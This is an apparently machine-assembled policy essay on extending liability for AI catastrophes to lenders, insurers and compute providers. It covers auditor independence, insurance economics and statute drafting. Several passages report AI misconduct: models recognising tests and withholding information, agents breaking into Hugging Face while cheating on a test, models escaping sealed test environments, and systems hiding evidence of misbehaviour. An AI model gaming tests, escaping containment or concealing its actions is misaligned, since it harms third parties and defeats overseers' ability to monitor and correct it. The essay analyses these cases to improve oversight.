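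A lender should ask to choose some of the people it interviews and to speak to them without their managers. The best evidence would be a specific account of a safety concern delaying a launch or changing a model, which the lender could compare with the records. It would be a bad sign if none of the interviewees could remember using the procedure they all described. Illinois will require large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and give directors a quarterly summary of what employees disclose. A lender could ask how many reports the company received and how long it took to resolve them.

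### Who pays the assessor

Most assessors depend on the developer for money or access, or for both.

| Assessor | Who pays | Main doubt about independence |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois auditor | The developer | It may soften its findings to keep the client |
| AIUC-1 auditor | The company seeking a certificate | Lenient auditors may attract more customers |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic | It has other business with Anthropic |
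| METR, at Anthropic | METR, from money it has raised | Anthropic controls its access |

Illinois bars auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, and it bars developers from making the auditor's pay depend on the result. But an auditor that expects to earn a fee every year still has a reason to please its client. Zeltser compares AIUC-1 to credit ratings, where the companies under review pay the agencies, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that their insurance business would lose money if the agents they certified caused harm. Like any insurer, though, it would pay only up to the policy limit, so losses above the limit don't add to that incentive.

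Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture would seem to fail that test. Thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn, which would make it awkward for Goodfire to review OpenAI independently.

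METR has more financial independence. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71m in six months, partly to pay for risk assessments. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's criticism of the February risk report shows that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. However, it can't make the company act on a finding, whereas a lender or compute provider can withhold money or chips.

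The liable firms could also pay for the assessment. An assessor that worked for a group of lenders would want to keep them as clients, and the lenders would lose money if it missed a problem. The assessor would still need the developer's permission to enter, so the loan agreement or the statute would have to guarantee access.

### What tests can miss

Even an honest assessor with full access may be unable to tell whether a model is safe, partly because models sometimes recognise tests. In research with Apollo, described in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI measured how often models deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to a task. Special training cut the rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI cautioned that the results might be misleading if models had become better at recognising tests.

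Suppose the trained model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 4% of the others. Its measured rate of misbehaviour would be 0.4%. In ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, the rate would be 4%, ten times higher. A lender should ask whether the assessor looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested, and should treat a low measured rate as weak evidence of safety if nobody did.

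A different weakness of capability tests is that they can become too easy. If last year's model and this year's both solve every problem in a cyberattack test, they get the same score even if the newer one could do far more damage. A low score can offer some reassurance, but a perfect score gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. Developers then have to build harder tests or rely on softer evidence, such as the survey that METR found unconvincing.

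Test results also may not carry over to the real world. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside a test's specific settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, added that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex, especially when several agents work together.

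Finally, an assessment can be out of date by the time it is published. On November 5th, METR published its review of the research-automation section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, six weeks after summarising its evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. A lender could still learn a lot from the review about how Anthropic reasons about risk, but could not assume that its findings applied to the newer model.

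### Conditions, monitoring and breaches

Since nobody can certify a model as safe, a lender, insurer or compute provider should set conditions that it can verify. Some credit agreements include promises of "reasonable" AI governance, which are too vague to verify. A better condition would require the developer to report, within 72 hours, any case in which a model reached a system it had no permission to use. Another could require an independent retest before the developer gave a model new powers, such as unsupervised internet access. The lender should specify the evidence it wants but leave release decisions to the developer, so that a court does not treat the lender as controlling the developer.

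A lender should check on a developer after certain events as well as on a regular schedule. An annual review would miss a model that the developer trained, used internally and replaced between visits. The developer should notify the lender when it starts using a more capable model internally, changes a major safeguard or suspends a model because of its behaviour. Illinois will require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and a lender could ask for the same summary. The lender should be suspicious if the developer's log records no incidents, since the developer may not be looking for them.

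The contract should also set out what happens after a breach. A late report might lead only to questions, while failure to report a model's escape from a test environment might suspend the next part of a loan, pause a training run or trigger an outside investigation at the developer's expense. Insurers may find it harder to impose consequences. Halbreich advises policyholders to insist on terms that prevent misstatements in an application from voiding the whole policy. Such terms protect the company's cover but weaken the penalty for a false answer.

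If a check finds a problem, a lender should keep its restrictions in place until someone independent has repeated the test, even if the developer says it has fixed the problem. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week review by METR and Redwood in the summer of 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had corrected the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this.

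### The 2026 break-ins as a test case

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Suppose a lender had reviewed OpenAI a month before the Hugging Face attack.

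Published work would have helped the lender ask good questions, but it contained no specific warning. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that the potential for harmful scheming would grow as models took on more complex tasks. METR reported in March 2026 that a staff member had spent three weeks testing Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A careful lender would have asked OpenAI how it contained and monitored its agents during tests, and whether anyone outside the company had tried to defeat those controls.

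A lender might have found out more from the company's own records. On July 20th, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that limited internal use of a model for long tasks had exposed failures that existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI had suspended access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access, so it had probably known about the failures for some time. They may have been unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face, but a lender entitled to be told about suspended models could have learned of them before the public did and asked for a review of other internal uses.

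An incident log might have been even more useful. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The claim has not been tested in court, and some of the incidents may have happened after June. But if OpenAI had recorded even a few of them by then, a lender that asked for the log would have had a much clearer warning than any system card could give.

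Both companies' break-ins happened during tests, so a condition requiring approval before each public release would not have prevented them. The condition most likely to have helped would require an independent engineer to confirm, before the developer runs capable agents on cybersecurity tasks, that the agents cannot reach outside systems. The engineer would repeat the inspection whenever the test environment changed. The developer would also have staff ready to stop the run if the agents did reach outside systems.

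Checking this condition does not require anyone to understand a model's intentions. An engineer can examine network connections and permissions much more reliably than a researcher can predict what a model will do. An agent might still find a route the engineer missed, so the developer would also need live monitoring and records that agents could not alter. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

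Inspecting an environment beforehand is also easier than reconstructing what happened inside it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A lender with a small technical staff would struggle to investigate an accident any better.

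The Illinois act might not have required a report of either company's break-ins. It defines a critical safety incident mostly by death, injury or catastrophic damage, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A liable lender would also have had little money at stake, because OpenAI could pay for an accident of this size, leaving no residual liability. A loan agreement would therefore need to treat the escape as a breach, however little damage it caused, so that the lender could demand better containment before a larger accident.

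## Whether liable parties would prevent harm or only limit their own losses

Critics of extended liability argue that a liable party tries to minimise its own expected loss, and that it may find cheaper ways to do this than making the developer safer. It can raise its price, exclude or cap the loss, take collateral or end the relationship. A lender with the right to demand better containment might therefore not use it. Liability could then change who pays for accidents without preventing many of them.

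The record in other industries is mixed. Cyber insurers largely limited their own losses, as critics would expect, while insurers of underground fuel tanks prevented thousands of leaks. For AI catastrophes, the critics are probably right that a liable party would only limit its own losses, unless it has many billions of dollars at stake and can verify what the developer does.

### What prevention is worth to an insurer

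Suppose a young developer with $1bn of assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500bn accident, and a $60m-a-year safety measure would cut that chance to 0.5%. The measure would reduce expected harm by $2.5bn a year, about 40 times its cost. An insurer would count only the fall in its own expected payments.

| Limit of cover | Insurer's yearly saving | Would it pay $60m? |
|---|---|---|
| $1bn, from one insurer | $5m | No |
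| $10bn, from one insurer | $50m | No |
| $50bn, from a pool of insurers | $250m | Yes |

The measure would save the developer only another $5m, so even with a $10bn policy, the developer and insurer together would save less than the measure cost. An insurer acting alone would need $12bn at stake to break even. Trout argues that insurers facing ruin take more care than their expected losses imply, so an insurer that a $10bn claim would bankrupt might fund the measure even if it cost $10m more than the insurer expected to save. But fear of ruin could hardly make up the much larger shortfall for an insurer with $1bn at stake.

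That insurer might still spend $60m on safety. Suppose its policy also covers routine claims, such as those over a chatbot's bad advice, which cost $200m a year. A different $60m programme that cut those claims by 40% would save $80m, so the insurer would pay for it and leave the chance of a catastrophe unchanged. A legislature that saw the safety spending and the falling claims could easily conclude that the scheme was working.

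A richer developer, with $100bn of assets, would reduce its expected losses by $500m a year by adopting the measure that halves the risk of catastrophe, so it should pay for the measure without an insurer's help. If the developer had overlooked it, even an insurer with only $1bn at stake could justify spending up to $5m a year on engineers to point it out.

The figures in the table also assume that the insurer owes its full limit whether or not the developer took the measure. Suppose instead that a statute made a lender liable for $10bn unless it had insisted on the measure. Insisting would then save the lender its whole expected loss of $100m, rather than half of it, so it would be willing to pay $60m for the measure. But victims would have no claim against a lender that had insisted.

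A rule that rewards care in this way still can't make anyone spend more than they stand to lose. Ramakrishnan gives an example in which a developer with $5bn of assets has a 2% chance of causing $200bn of damage. An advanced safety regime costs $50m and cuts the risk to 0.5%, while a comprehensive one costs $200m and cuts it to 0.1%. The comprehensive regime would be best for society. Under negligence, the developer would pay for the advanced regime if that were certain to satisfy a court. But it would not pay $200m for the comprehensive one, because its expected loss from doing nothing is only $100m (2% of its $5bn).

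### Price, exclusions, collateral and exit

Whether a liable party can protect itself without improving safety depends on the method it uses and on what the law allows.

Charging a higher price protects a lender whatever the developer does, but it encourages the developer to take precautions only if they lower the price. Setting such a price requires a reasonable estimate of the risk. Insurers have sometimes estimated risk well even for rare accidents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that early nuclear insurers expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation. A later study found that this was roughly right, while a government report of the time had estimated one per 20,000 years.

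An insurer can easily exclude a risk, but it then gives up the premium for covering it. Suppose an insurer could charge $130m a year for catastrophe cover that costs it $100m a year on average. If it excluded catastrophes, it would lose $30m a year in profit. It would still exclude them if it couldn't tell whether the average cost was $100m or $500m, or if a single accident could bankrupt it, and both are true of AI catastrophes today.

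Even supporters of AI insurance recommend some exclusions. Trout and colleagues, who include people from insurers, brokers, AI developers and universities, say three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a fault in one model could lead to claims from thousands of businesses at once. They advise insurers to exclude losses from such failures for now and find other ways to cover them. Their plan covers AI agents in general. They expect the worst catastrophes to need purpose-built institutions, such as a mutual insurer for frontier developers.

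Lenders and compute providers could not write a similar exclusion if a statute let victims sue them directly. They could ask the developer to promise to reimburse them, but that promise would be worth little if an accident bankrupted the developer. A compute provider might also try to cap its losses by renting out chips through a subsidiary with few assets. To prevent this, the statute would have to make the parent company liable too.

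Taking collateral from a developer mostly limits the lender's own losses. If a lender takes a claim on $500m of the developer's cash, the lender will lose less after a catastrophe, but the developer would have lost that cash anyway, so it has no new reason to be careful. Collateral would encourage care if it came from someone who previously had nothing at stake, such as a shareholder who guaranteed the developer's debts and could influence its decisions.

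A lender's withdrawal reduces risk only if the developer can't find another lender and so has to improve its safety practices or stop. This would prevent accidents even if nobody examined the developer's models closely, but society would also lose whatever good the models would have done.

### Cyber insurance

In the 2010s, American officials hoped that insurers would make companies' computers safer. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) trace the cyber-insurance market to a 2002 California law that required companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. Victims began to sue, and companies bought insurance against the cost. A 2015 study that they cite put the average breached company's legal costs at $1.07m, compared with $170,000 for notifying people.

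The Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts in 2012 on how to expand the market. Officials and companies expected insurers to learn from their claims which defences worked, offer discounts to customers that used them, and update the requirements every year, much faster than a government could.

But insurers could not tell which customers were secure. They relied on long questionnaires about measures such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to turn this on for some old accounts. Most insurers therefore set premiums by the customer's revenue and industry. A company that improved its defences paid about the same as before, so it gained little from the effort.

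Insurers could have sent specialists to test customers' systems. Schwarcz and Wolff write that many kept using questionnaires because more demanding checks could upset clients and drive them to competitors. The insurers had money at stake and some power to impose conditions, but competition discouraged them from using that power. An insurer of AI developers would face the same pressure unless every insurer had to carry out the same checks.

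The weakness of this approach became obvious in 2019 and 2020, when ransomware claims rose sharply. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a company's data and demand payment to release it. Insurers had not expected the surge and doubled or tripled premiums for many customers. Many insurers also excluded attacks by governments and on critical infrastructure, and strictly limited how much cyber cover they sold. They feared that a flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud could lead to claims from a large share of their customers at once.

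Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do much the same, and conclude that only direct regulation is likely to change developers' practices substantially. They want governments to require reports of AI harms, along with audits and tests, before a large insurance market develops. Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents only in 2022. If it had done so 20 years earlier, they argue, insurers and governments would know far more about which defences work.

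Schwarcz and Wolff's history of cyber insurance is persuasive, but it doesn't show that regulators would have done better. They concede that regulators would also struggle to choose the right safeguards for AI. Their case for compulsory reporting is stronger, because insurers and regulators both need the information and no company has much reason to volunteer it.

Shauhin Talesh, who interviewed and observed people in the cyber insurance industry for a book, also found that insurers' risk-management services gave customers an appearance of legitimacy but did not improve data security. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means of verification that would have let insurers impose discipline.

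### Whether cyber insurers' requirements reduce losses

The criticism is partly out of date, because insurers have since agreed on some minimum defences, which Trout and colleagues say include multi-factor authentication. They believe insurers could have reduced the ransomware surge by insisting on such defences earlier, but competition for customers had weakened the insurers' bargaining position. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. That is plausible, though companies also had other reasons to adopt it.

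There is fair evidence that some of the defences work. InsuranceNewsNet's *Groundbreaking research from Marsh McLennan reveals direct link between key cybersecurity controls* reports that companies that fixed serious software flaws within seven days were half as likely to suffer a cyber incident. Only 24% of the companies studied did so. Marsh McLennan says insurers commonly require all the key defences in its study. Aon's *Tackling Ransomware* found that a company's defences were more closely related to the frequency of ransomware claims than to the frequency of other claims. Marsh McLennan and Aon are both brokers that advise clients on these defences, and companies that fix flaws quickly may be more careful in other ways.

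*A meta-review of security control effectiveness* (2024) combined academic and industry studies and found that the most effective defence was reducing and monitoring the parts of a network that attackers could reach, followed by fixing flaws quickly. Companies that moved their email to the cloud or avoided certain remote-access products also made fewer insurance claims. An insurer can often detect these products from outside a company's network, so it doesn't have to rely on a questionnaire.

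*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 American organisations that suffered ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 similar ones that had not reported any. The two groups had similar defences in 2018. By 2022 the victims had products for an average of 2.42 of five basic security functions, compared with 1.93 for the others. The paper also cites earlier research finding that companies that install security products before an attack are less likely to suffer a data breach.

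The study did not examine insurance, so it can't show whether insurers influenced either group. But it suggests that many organisations improved their defences only after a serious loss. Society can't rely on AI catastrophes to make developers improve their safety practices.

Together, these studies show that good defences reduce losses and that insurers now require some of them, but not that the requirements caused companies to adopt the defences. To test that, researchers would have to compare companies whose insurers imposed a requirement with similar companies whose insurers did not.

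### Fuel tanks and oil wells

Evidence from pollution comes closer to such a test. American law requires most owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay for leaks, typically up to $500,000 or $1m. Many states set up public funds to provide this cover and usually charged owners the same whatever the condition of their tanks. Michigan closed its fund to new claims in 1995, so owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for tanks that were likely to leak.

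Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, used 14 years of data on individual sites and found that switching from a public fund to private insurance reduced tank leaks by more than 20%. Over eight years, this prevented more than 3,000 leaks in one state, with benefits of over $400m. Owners closed or replaced dangerous tanks before they leaked, because keeping them had become more expensive.

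The comparison shows that the design of insurance affects how much care owners take, so a flat-rate public fund for AI catastrophes would probably repeat the mistake that Michigan corrected. The comparison is between two kinds of insurance, so it doesn't show that insured owners took more care than uninsured ones would have.

In the early 2000s, Texas began to require oil and gas producers to post bonds. Under a surety bond, a financial company promises to pay the state if a producer fails to clean up its wells, and can then claim the money back from the producer. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could separate the requirement's effects from those of oil prices and other changes because the requirement reached different producers at different times for reasons close to random.

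About 5% of producers left the industry immediately, most of them small and many with poor environmental records. The smallest 80% of the remaining producers cut their output by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% did not change theirs. Environmental results, including those for groundwater, improved sharply.

Here, a backer's refusal to deal with a risky company prevented harm, because a producer that couldn't get a bond could not continue without one. A bond requirement for AI might similarly drive out developers that could not pay for even a modest accident, but it would probably have little effect on a company as rich as Anthropic, just as the oil requirement had little effect on the largest producers. Bellon's finding that factories polluted more once their lenders were largely free of liability is consistent with these results.

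### Why some insurers reduce harm

Legal scholars have drawn opposite lessons from cases like these. In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that insurers can often regulate safety better than governments because insurers collect data on accidents, adjust prices, refuse bad risks, set conditions and lose money if they misjudge risks. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) reply that insurers often lack the information or the incentive to reduce losses. For example, when an insurer pays for safety research, its competitors may benefit as much as it does.

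Abraham has since become more hopeful that AI insurance will be available. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that it will grow into a "thriving" business, as cyber insurance did. They put the cyber insurance market at $16.6bn in the United States alone, whereas Trout and colleagues put it at about $16bn worldwide and think it has stalled. Trout and colleagues also report that insurance pays for only 28% of the losses from an average breach at businesses with cyber cover. Abraham's two positions are compatible because an insurer can make money from a risk without reducing it.

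The differences between the industries explain much of the disagreement.

| | Fuel tanks | Cyberattacks | AI catastrophes in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical loss compared with cover | Usually smaller | Often larger | Far larger |
| What an outsider can observe | Age and type of tank | Some defences | Some safeguards, but not whether a model is safe |
| Past accidents to learn from | Many | Many, but often unreported | None |
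| How fast the risk changes | Slowly | Quickly, as attackers adapt | Quickly, as developers release new models |
| Can a company operate without cover? | No | Usually | Yes |

The benefit of preventing a fuel leak averaged about $130,000 in Yin, Kunreuther and White's study, well within the insurance cover that the law required. An insurer that prevented a leak therefore received much of the benefit to society. In cyber insurance, many losses were also small enough for insurers to pay, but insurers could not tell which customers were careful, and bearing a large share of the losses would not have solved that problem.

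A legislature can change some of these conditions for AI. It can forbid frontier developers to operate without insurance, require a large enough pool, and make developers report incidents. It can't slow the technology's rate of change or supply a record of past catastrophes. Trout and colleagues suggest basing prices partly on tests of current systems, since models can change faster than insurers can collect claims data. But the break-ins of 2026 showed that tests can miss important dangers.

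Liability is also likely to favour containment, monitoring and security over research whose results are uncertain, even when that research is worth funding. If the $60m paid for better isolation of test environments, engineers working for the $50bn pool could check most of the work, and the pool would expect to save close to $250m. If the developer instead spent the $60m on research to make its models more honest, and the pool thought there was only a 20% chance that the research would halve the risk, the expected saving would fall to $50m. The pool would not pay for the research, even though society would gain $500m from it on average.

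Investors could provide some of the money that insurers lack. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds for AI developers. Investors would put money into a separate company and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose the money if a defined catastrophe occurred. If investors in $50bn of these bonds believed the $60m measure would halve the risk, competition could cut the developer's payments by up to $250m a year. But investors would have little power over the developer after buying the bonds, so the terms would have to require it to maintain the measure.

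### Punitive damages after smaller accidents

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a different answer for harms too large for anyone to pay for. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, he imagines an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation on that scale would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the death toll could be even higher. Weil would have courts award punitive damages, a sum beyond compensation, after a smaller accident that revealed the larger risk, so that the developer would pay for that risk while it still had the money.

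Suppose a developer with $100bn of assets has a 1% chance each year of causing the $500bn accident. The accident would leave victims with $400bn of unpaid losses, so the expected shortfall is $4bn a year. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10% chance each year of causing a smaller accident, such as a worm that escapes from a test and does $200m of damage. If courts awarded $40bn in punitive damages after each smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay $4bn a year in punitive damages, which equals the shortfall.

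Punitive damages would make the developer willing to spend more on precautions. A $1bn precaution that halved both risks would reduce expected harm by about $2.5bn, but under ordinary liability it would save the developer only about $0.5bn. Punitive damages would raise that saving to about $2.5bn, so the developer would take the precaution.

Weil's approach depends on a smaller accident happening before the catastrophe and on the developer being able to pay the punitive award. If the catastrophe came first, courts would never have a chance to award punitive damages. The young developer with $1bn of assets could not pay even a $40bn award, and the award would have to be $400bn if the smaller accident was no more likely than the catastrophe.

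Developers might also concentrate on preventing the accidents that trigger the award. A filter that stopped small worms from escaping but did nothing about the most dangerous ones would save the developer billions without making a catastrophe less likely. A court would have to determine whether the developer had reduced the larger risk and adjust the award accordingly.

Estimating that risk would be difficult. The right award would be $4bn if a court decided that one in 100 such accidents would have turned into the catastrophe, but $400m if it decided that one in 1,000 would have. Experts could easily disagree tenfold about an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face.

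American law is another obstacle, because punitive damages normally require outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to others' safety. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The $40bn in the example is 200 times the $200m of damage. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. Weil's award would reflect harm that had not happened to anyone. A legislature could authorise such penalties in advance, but courts might still strike down very large ones.

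Punitive damages would also do little by themselves to make lenders, insurers or compute providers check developers' safety practices. California, for example, doesn't allow insurers to pay punitive damages for a policyholder, so an insurer there would have no extra reason to examine a developer. To make lenders or compute providers respond, a statute would have to make them liable for part of the award.

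A very large award could even make a developer more reckless. Ramakrishnan points out that a company facing ruin has less to lose from a second accident, so between the first accident and the court's judgment it might speed up a risky project in the hope of earning enough to survive. He makes this point about liability in general, but it applies especially to a penalty deliberately set far above the damage done.

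### Why liability can discourage investigation

A developer that expected to pay $40bn after a $200m accident would have a powerful reason to hide the accident. Ordinary liability has a milder version of this effect. When a company tests a product and records a danger, victims can use the record to prove that the product harmed them and that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages as well as compensation. The company can also cite its testing as proof of reasonable care, but, as Ramakrishnan argues, it may still decide that it is legally safer not to test.

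Strict liability would not remove this incentive, because victims would still have to prove that the developer's model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, its logs may show that an attacker used it. If the developer publishes the weights, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used, even though publication makes misuse more likely. Negligence at least provides a check that strict liability lacks, because a jury might find the decision to publish careless.

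Other dangerous industries have the same problem, but regulators often require companies in those industries to test products and report the results. Outsiders depend more heavily on frontier developers, which have most of the expertise and information about their own models. Ramakrishnan therefore considers the loss of information especially serious for AI.

When cyber insurers try to limit their losses on a current claim, they can make future claims harder to prevent. They supply lawyers to oversee investigations after an attack. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because the victims' lawyers might obtain the record. Insurers then lack the data they need to work out which safeguards prevent attacks.

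A lender's check of an AI developer could have the same trouble. The developer might insist that its lawyers control the assessor's report, or that the assessor give the worst findings orally. Either would make it harder for victims to use the findings, and for the lender to confirm later that the developer had fixed the problems they describe.

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways to change these incentives. A developer could owe extra damages if it failed to discover or disclose a harmful incident, or if it had not hired competent, independent evaluators to look for that kind of harm. After certain catastrophes, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had no such evaluators. A legislature could penalise a developer for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer had used, if the omission plausibly led to a catastrophe.

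Extra damages for hiding an incident would have to be large to make disclosure the cheaper choice. Suppose a developer would owe $200m if it disclosed an incident, and victims would have a 25% chance of discovering the incident if it did not. Hiding it would cost the developer $50m on average. Tripling the damages for hidden incidents would raise this to $150m, which is still less than the cost of disclosure. The damages would have to be more than four times the harm before disclosure became cheaper, and a developer that could not afford them might hide the incident anyway.

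Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability can fully solve the problem. In 2024 he wrote that detailed safety regulation might be premature and that governments should build on tort law instead. He now thinks that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging, and that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce the risks under the supervision of officials or independent experts.

Such a duty would make a lender's check more useful. If the law already required a developer to test its models and record incidents, the developer could not avoid creating those records by refusing to answer the lender's questions. The lender could read the test results with little effort and refuse further credit if they were bad. The developer might still choose easy tests, so the lender would need an independent assessor to judge the tests.

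## Drafting the rule

A lender will read a developer's test results if it could lose money by ignoring them. To create that risk, a statute has to specify who owes how much, and after which accidents. Under one possible draft clause, when a frontier developer's model causes a qualifying accident, each of the developer's lenders must pay a share of the damages that the developer and its insurers cannot pay, up to twice the amount of that lender's loan. Lenders are the simplest example, but a rule for shareholders or compute providers would involve most of the same choices.

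### Developers, deals and harms

The statute could identify frontier developers by computing power, by revenue, or through a list that a regulator keeps. Computing power is the best starting point, because cloud companies already measure it and it identifies a developer before its model earns money. A fixed threshold will go out of date as training methods improve, so a regulator should be able to change it. The statute should also combine the computing power of companies with the same owner, so that a developer cannot stay below the threshold by dividing its work between subsidiaries.

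If the statute covers every model such a developer trains, it doesn't need a general definition of AI, which insurers have found hard to write. Bloomberg Law quotes one policy that defines AI as a system that uses "human-defined objectives" to make predictions or decisions, and another that covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy". Under the first definition, a lender could argue that it owed nothing for an agent that had set its own goals.

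The word "loan" needs a careful definition, because a developer can get credit without borrowing from a bank. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic has promised to pay more than $70bn for computing power over the next 12 months, over $450bn by 2030 and another $450bn by 2045. If the clause counted all these promises as loans, Anthropic's suppliers could owe up to $1,800bn, and few would sign such contracts. It would be better to count only money someone has advanced, including money advanced to another company to buy chips for the developer.

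The list of qualifying accidents can be short, because a lender with residual liability owes nothing until the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that excessive litigation is least worrying when the trigger for liability is clear and rare. They also think the case for liability is strongest when the victims are outsiders. A customer can negotiate with the developer over who bears a loss, but a patient whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack has no contract with the developer.

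A drafter could borrow the casualty and damage thresholds in the Illinois act and add attacks that a criminal carries out with a model's help. The rule also has to describe the link between the model and the harm. The phrase "arising out of", which some insurance exclusions use, might cover an attack in which the criminal used a chatbot only to correct the spelling in a ransom note. Requiring proof that the attack would have failed without the model would defeat many good claims. A reasonable compromise is to require that the model made a substantial difference to the harm.

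### The standard and the shares

Under strict liability, courts would not have to judge how well a lender investigated, and the lender would always have a reason to reduce the risk further. A negligence rule would protect a careful lender from liability, but nobody will know what a court considers reasonable until after the first accident. Liability for breaching a duty defined by statute is the most predictable standard, and the most suitable for compute providers at present, but it gives a lender no reason to do more than the statute lists.

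The draft clause combines strict liability with a low cap. A lender can negotiate conditions before it pays out any money, so it has more opportunity than most parties to act on what it learns. If lenders prove unable to tell careful developers from careless ones, the cap limits how much the clause raises the cost of credit.

The drafter must also decide how to divide damages among the liable firms. Suppose one bank has lent a developer $9bn, another has lent $1bn, and an accident leaves $8bn of damages unpaid. Without a cap, joint and several liability would let victims collect the full $8bn from the smaller lender, so small lenders would probably avoid frontier developers. Proportional liability would charge the banks $7.2bn and $0.8bn. Lenders could price that risk more easily, but victims would not be paid in full if either bank failed.

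Drafters must separately decide whether to make lenders' liability residual, so that lenders owe only the damages the developer cannot pay. Letting victims sue lenders from the first dollar would add defendants to every claim, and would give lenders a reason to prevent accidents that the developer could pay for and already has a reason to prevent. Residual liability keeps lenders out of ordinary lawsuits, but gives them less reason to pay attention to small accidents that might warn of larger ones. The loan agreement can make up for this by treating serious incidents as breaches.

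### The price of a capped liability

Suppose a bank lends $5bn and there is a 1% chance each year of an accident big enough to make it owe the full $10bn. Its expected cost is $100m a year, or two percentage points of interest. If a $5m safety check led the developer to fix a weakness and halved that chance, the bank's expected cost would fall by $50m a year. The bank could then cover the remaining cost and the check by charging 1.1 points extra, and could win business from a rival that did no check and charged two points extra.

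The check pays for itself if the yearly chance of an accident is above one in 1,000. Banks could easily disagree about whether a developer's risk is that high. A bank that thought the chance was one in 5,000 would charge a little more for the loan and skip the check. If one lender did pay for a check, the others would benefit from the resulting fix without paying, so the statute should let lenders hire one assessor and share the cost.

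### Section 11 and the due-diligence defence

Banks already work under a similar rule when they sell a company's shares to the public. Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over material misstatements or omissions in a registration statement, the disclosure document for an offering. HUB International's *IPO Litigation Risk* (2026) explains that investors can sue the company, its directors and officers, and the underwriters without proving an intent to deceive. An underwriter's liability cannot exceed the total price of the shares it underwrote.

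An underwriter has a due-diligence defence that the company lacks. According to Daeryun Law, a law firm, a defendant must prove that it carried out a reasonable investigation and then believed, on reasonable grounds, that the registration statement was accurate when it took effect. The burden of proof matters because the underwriter holds the records of its investigation, while investors would struggle to prove what it had failed to do.

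Courts have refused to let underwriters rely on a company's word. In *Escott v. BarChris Construction* (1968), a federal court in New York rejected the defence of a bond offering's underwriters, who had put sensible questions to the company's managers but had not checked the answers against its contracts and minutes. Underwriters can usually accept material that an expert has certified, such as audited accounts, without investigating it themselves. But in 2004 the court hearing claims over WorldCom's bonds held that warning signs can oblige underwriters to investigate even audited accounts.

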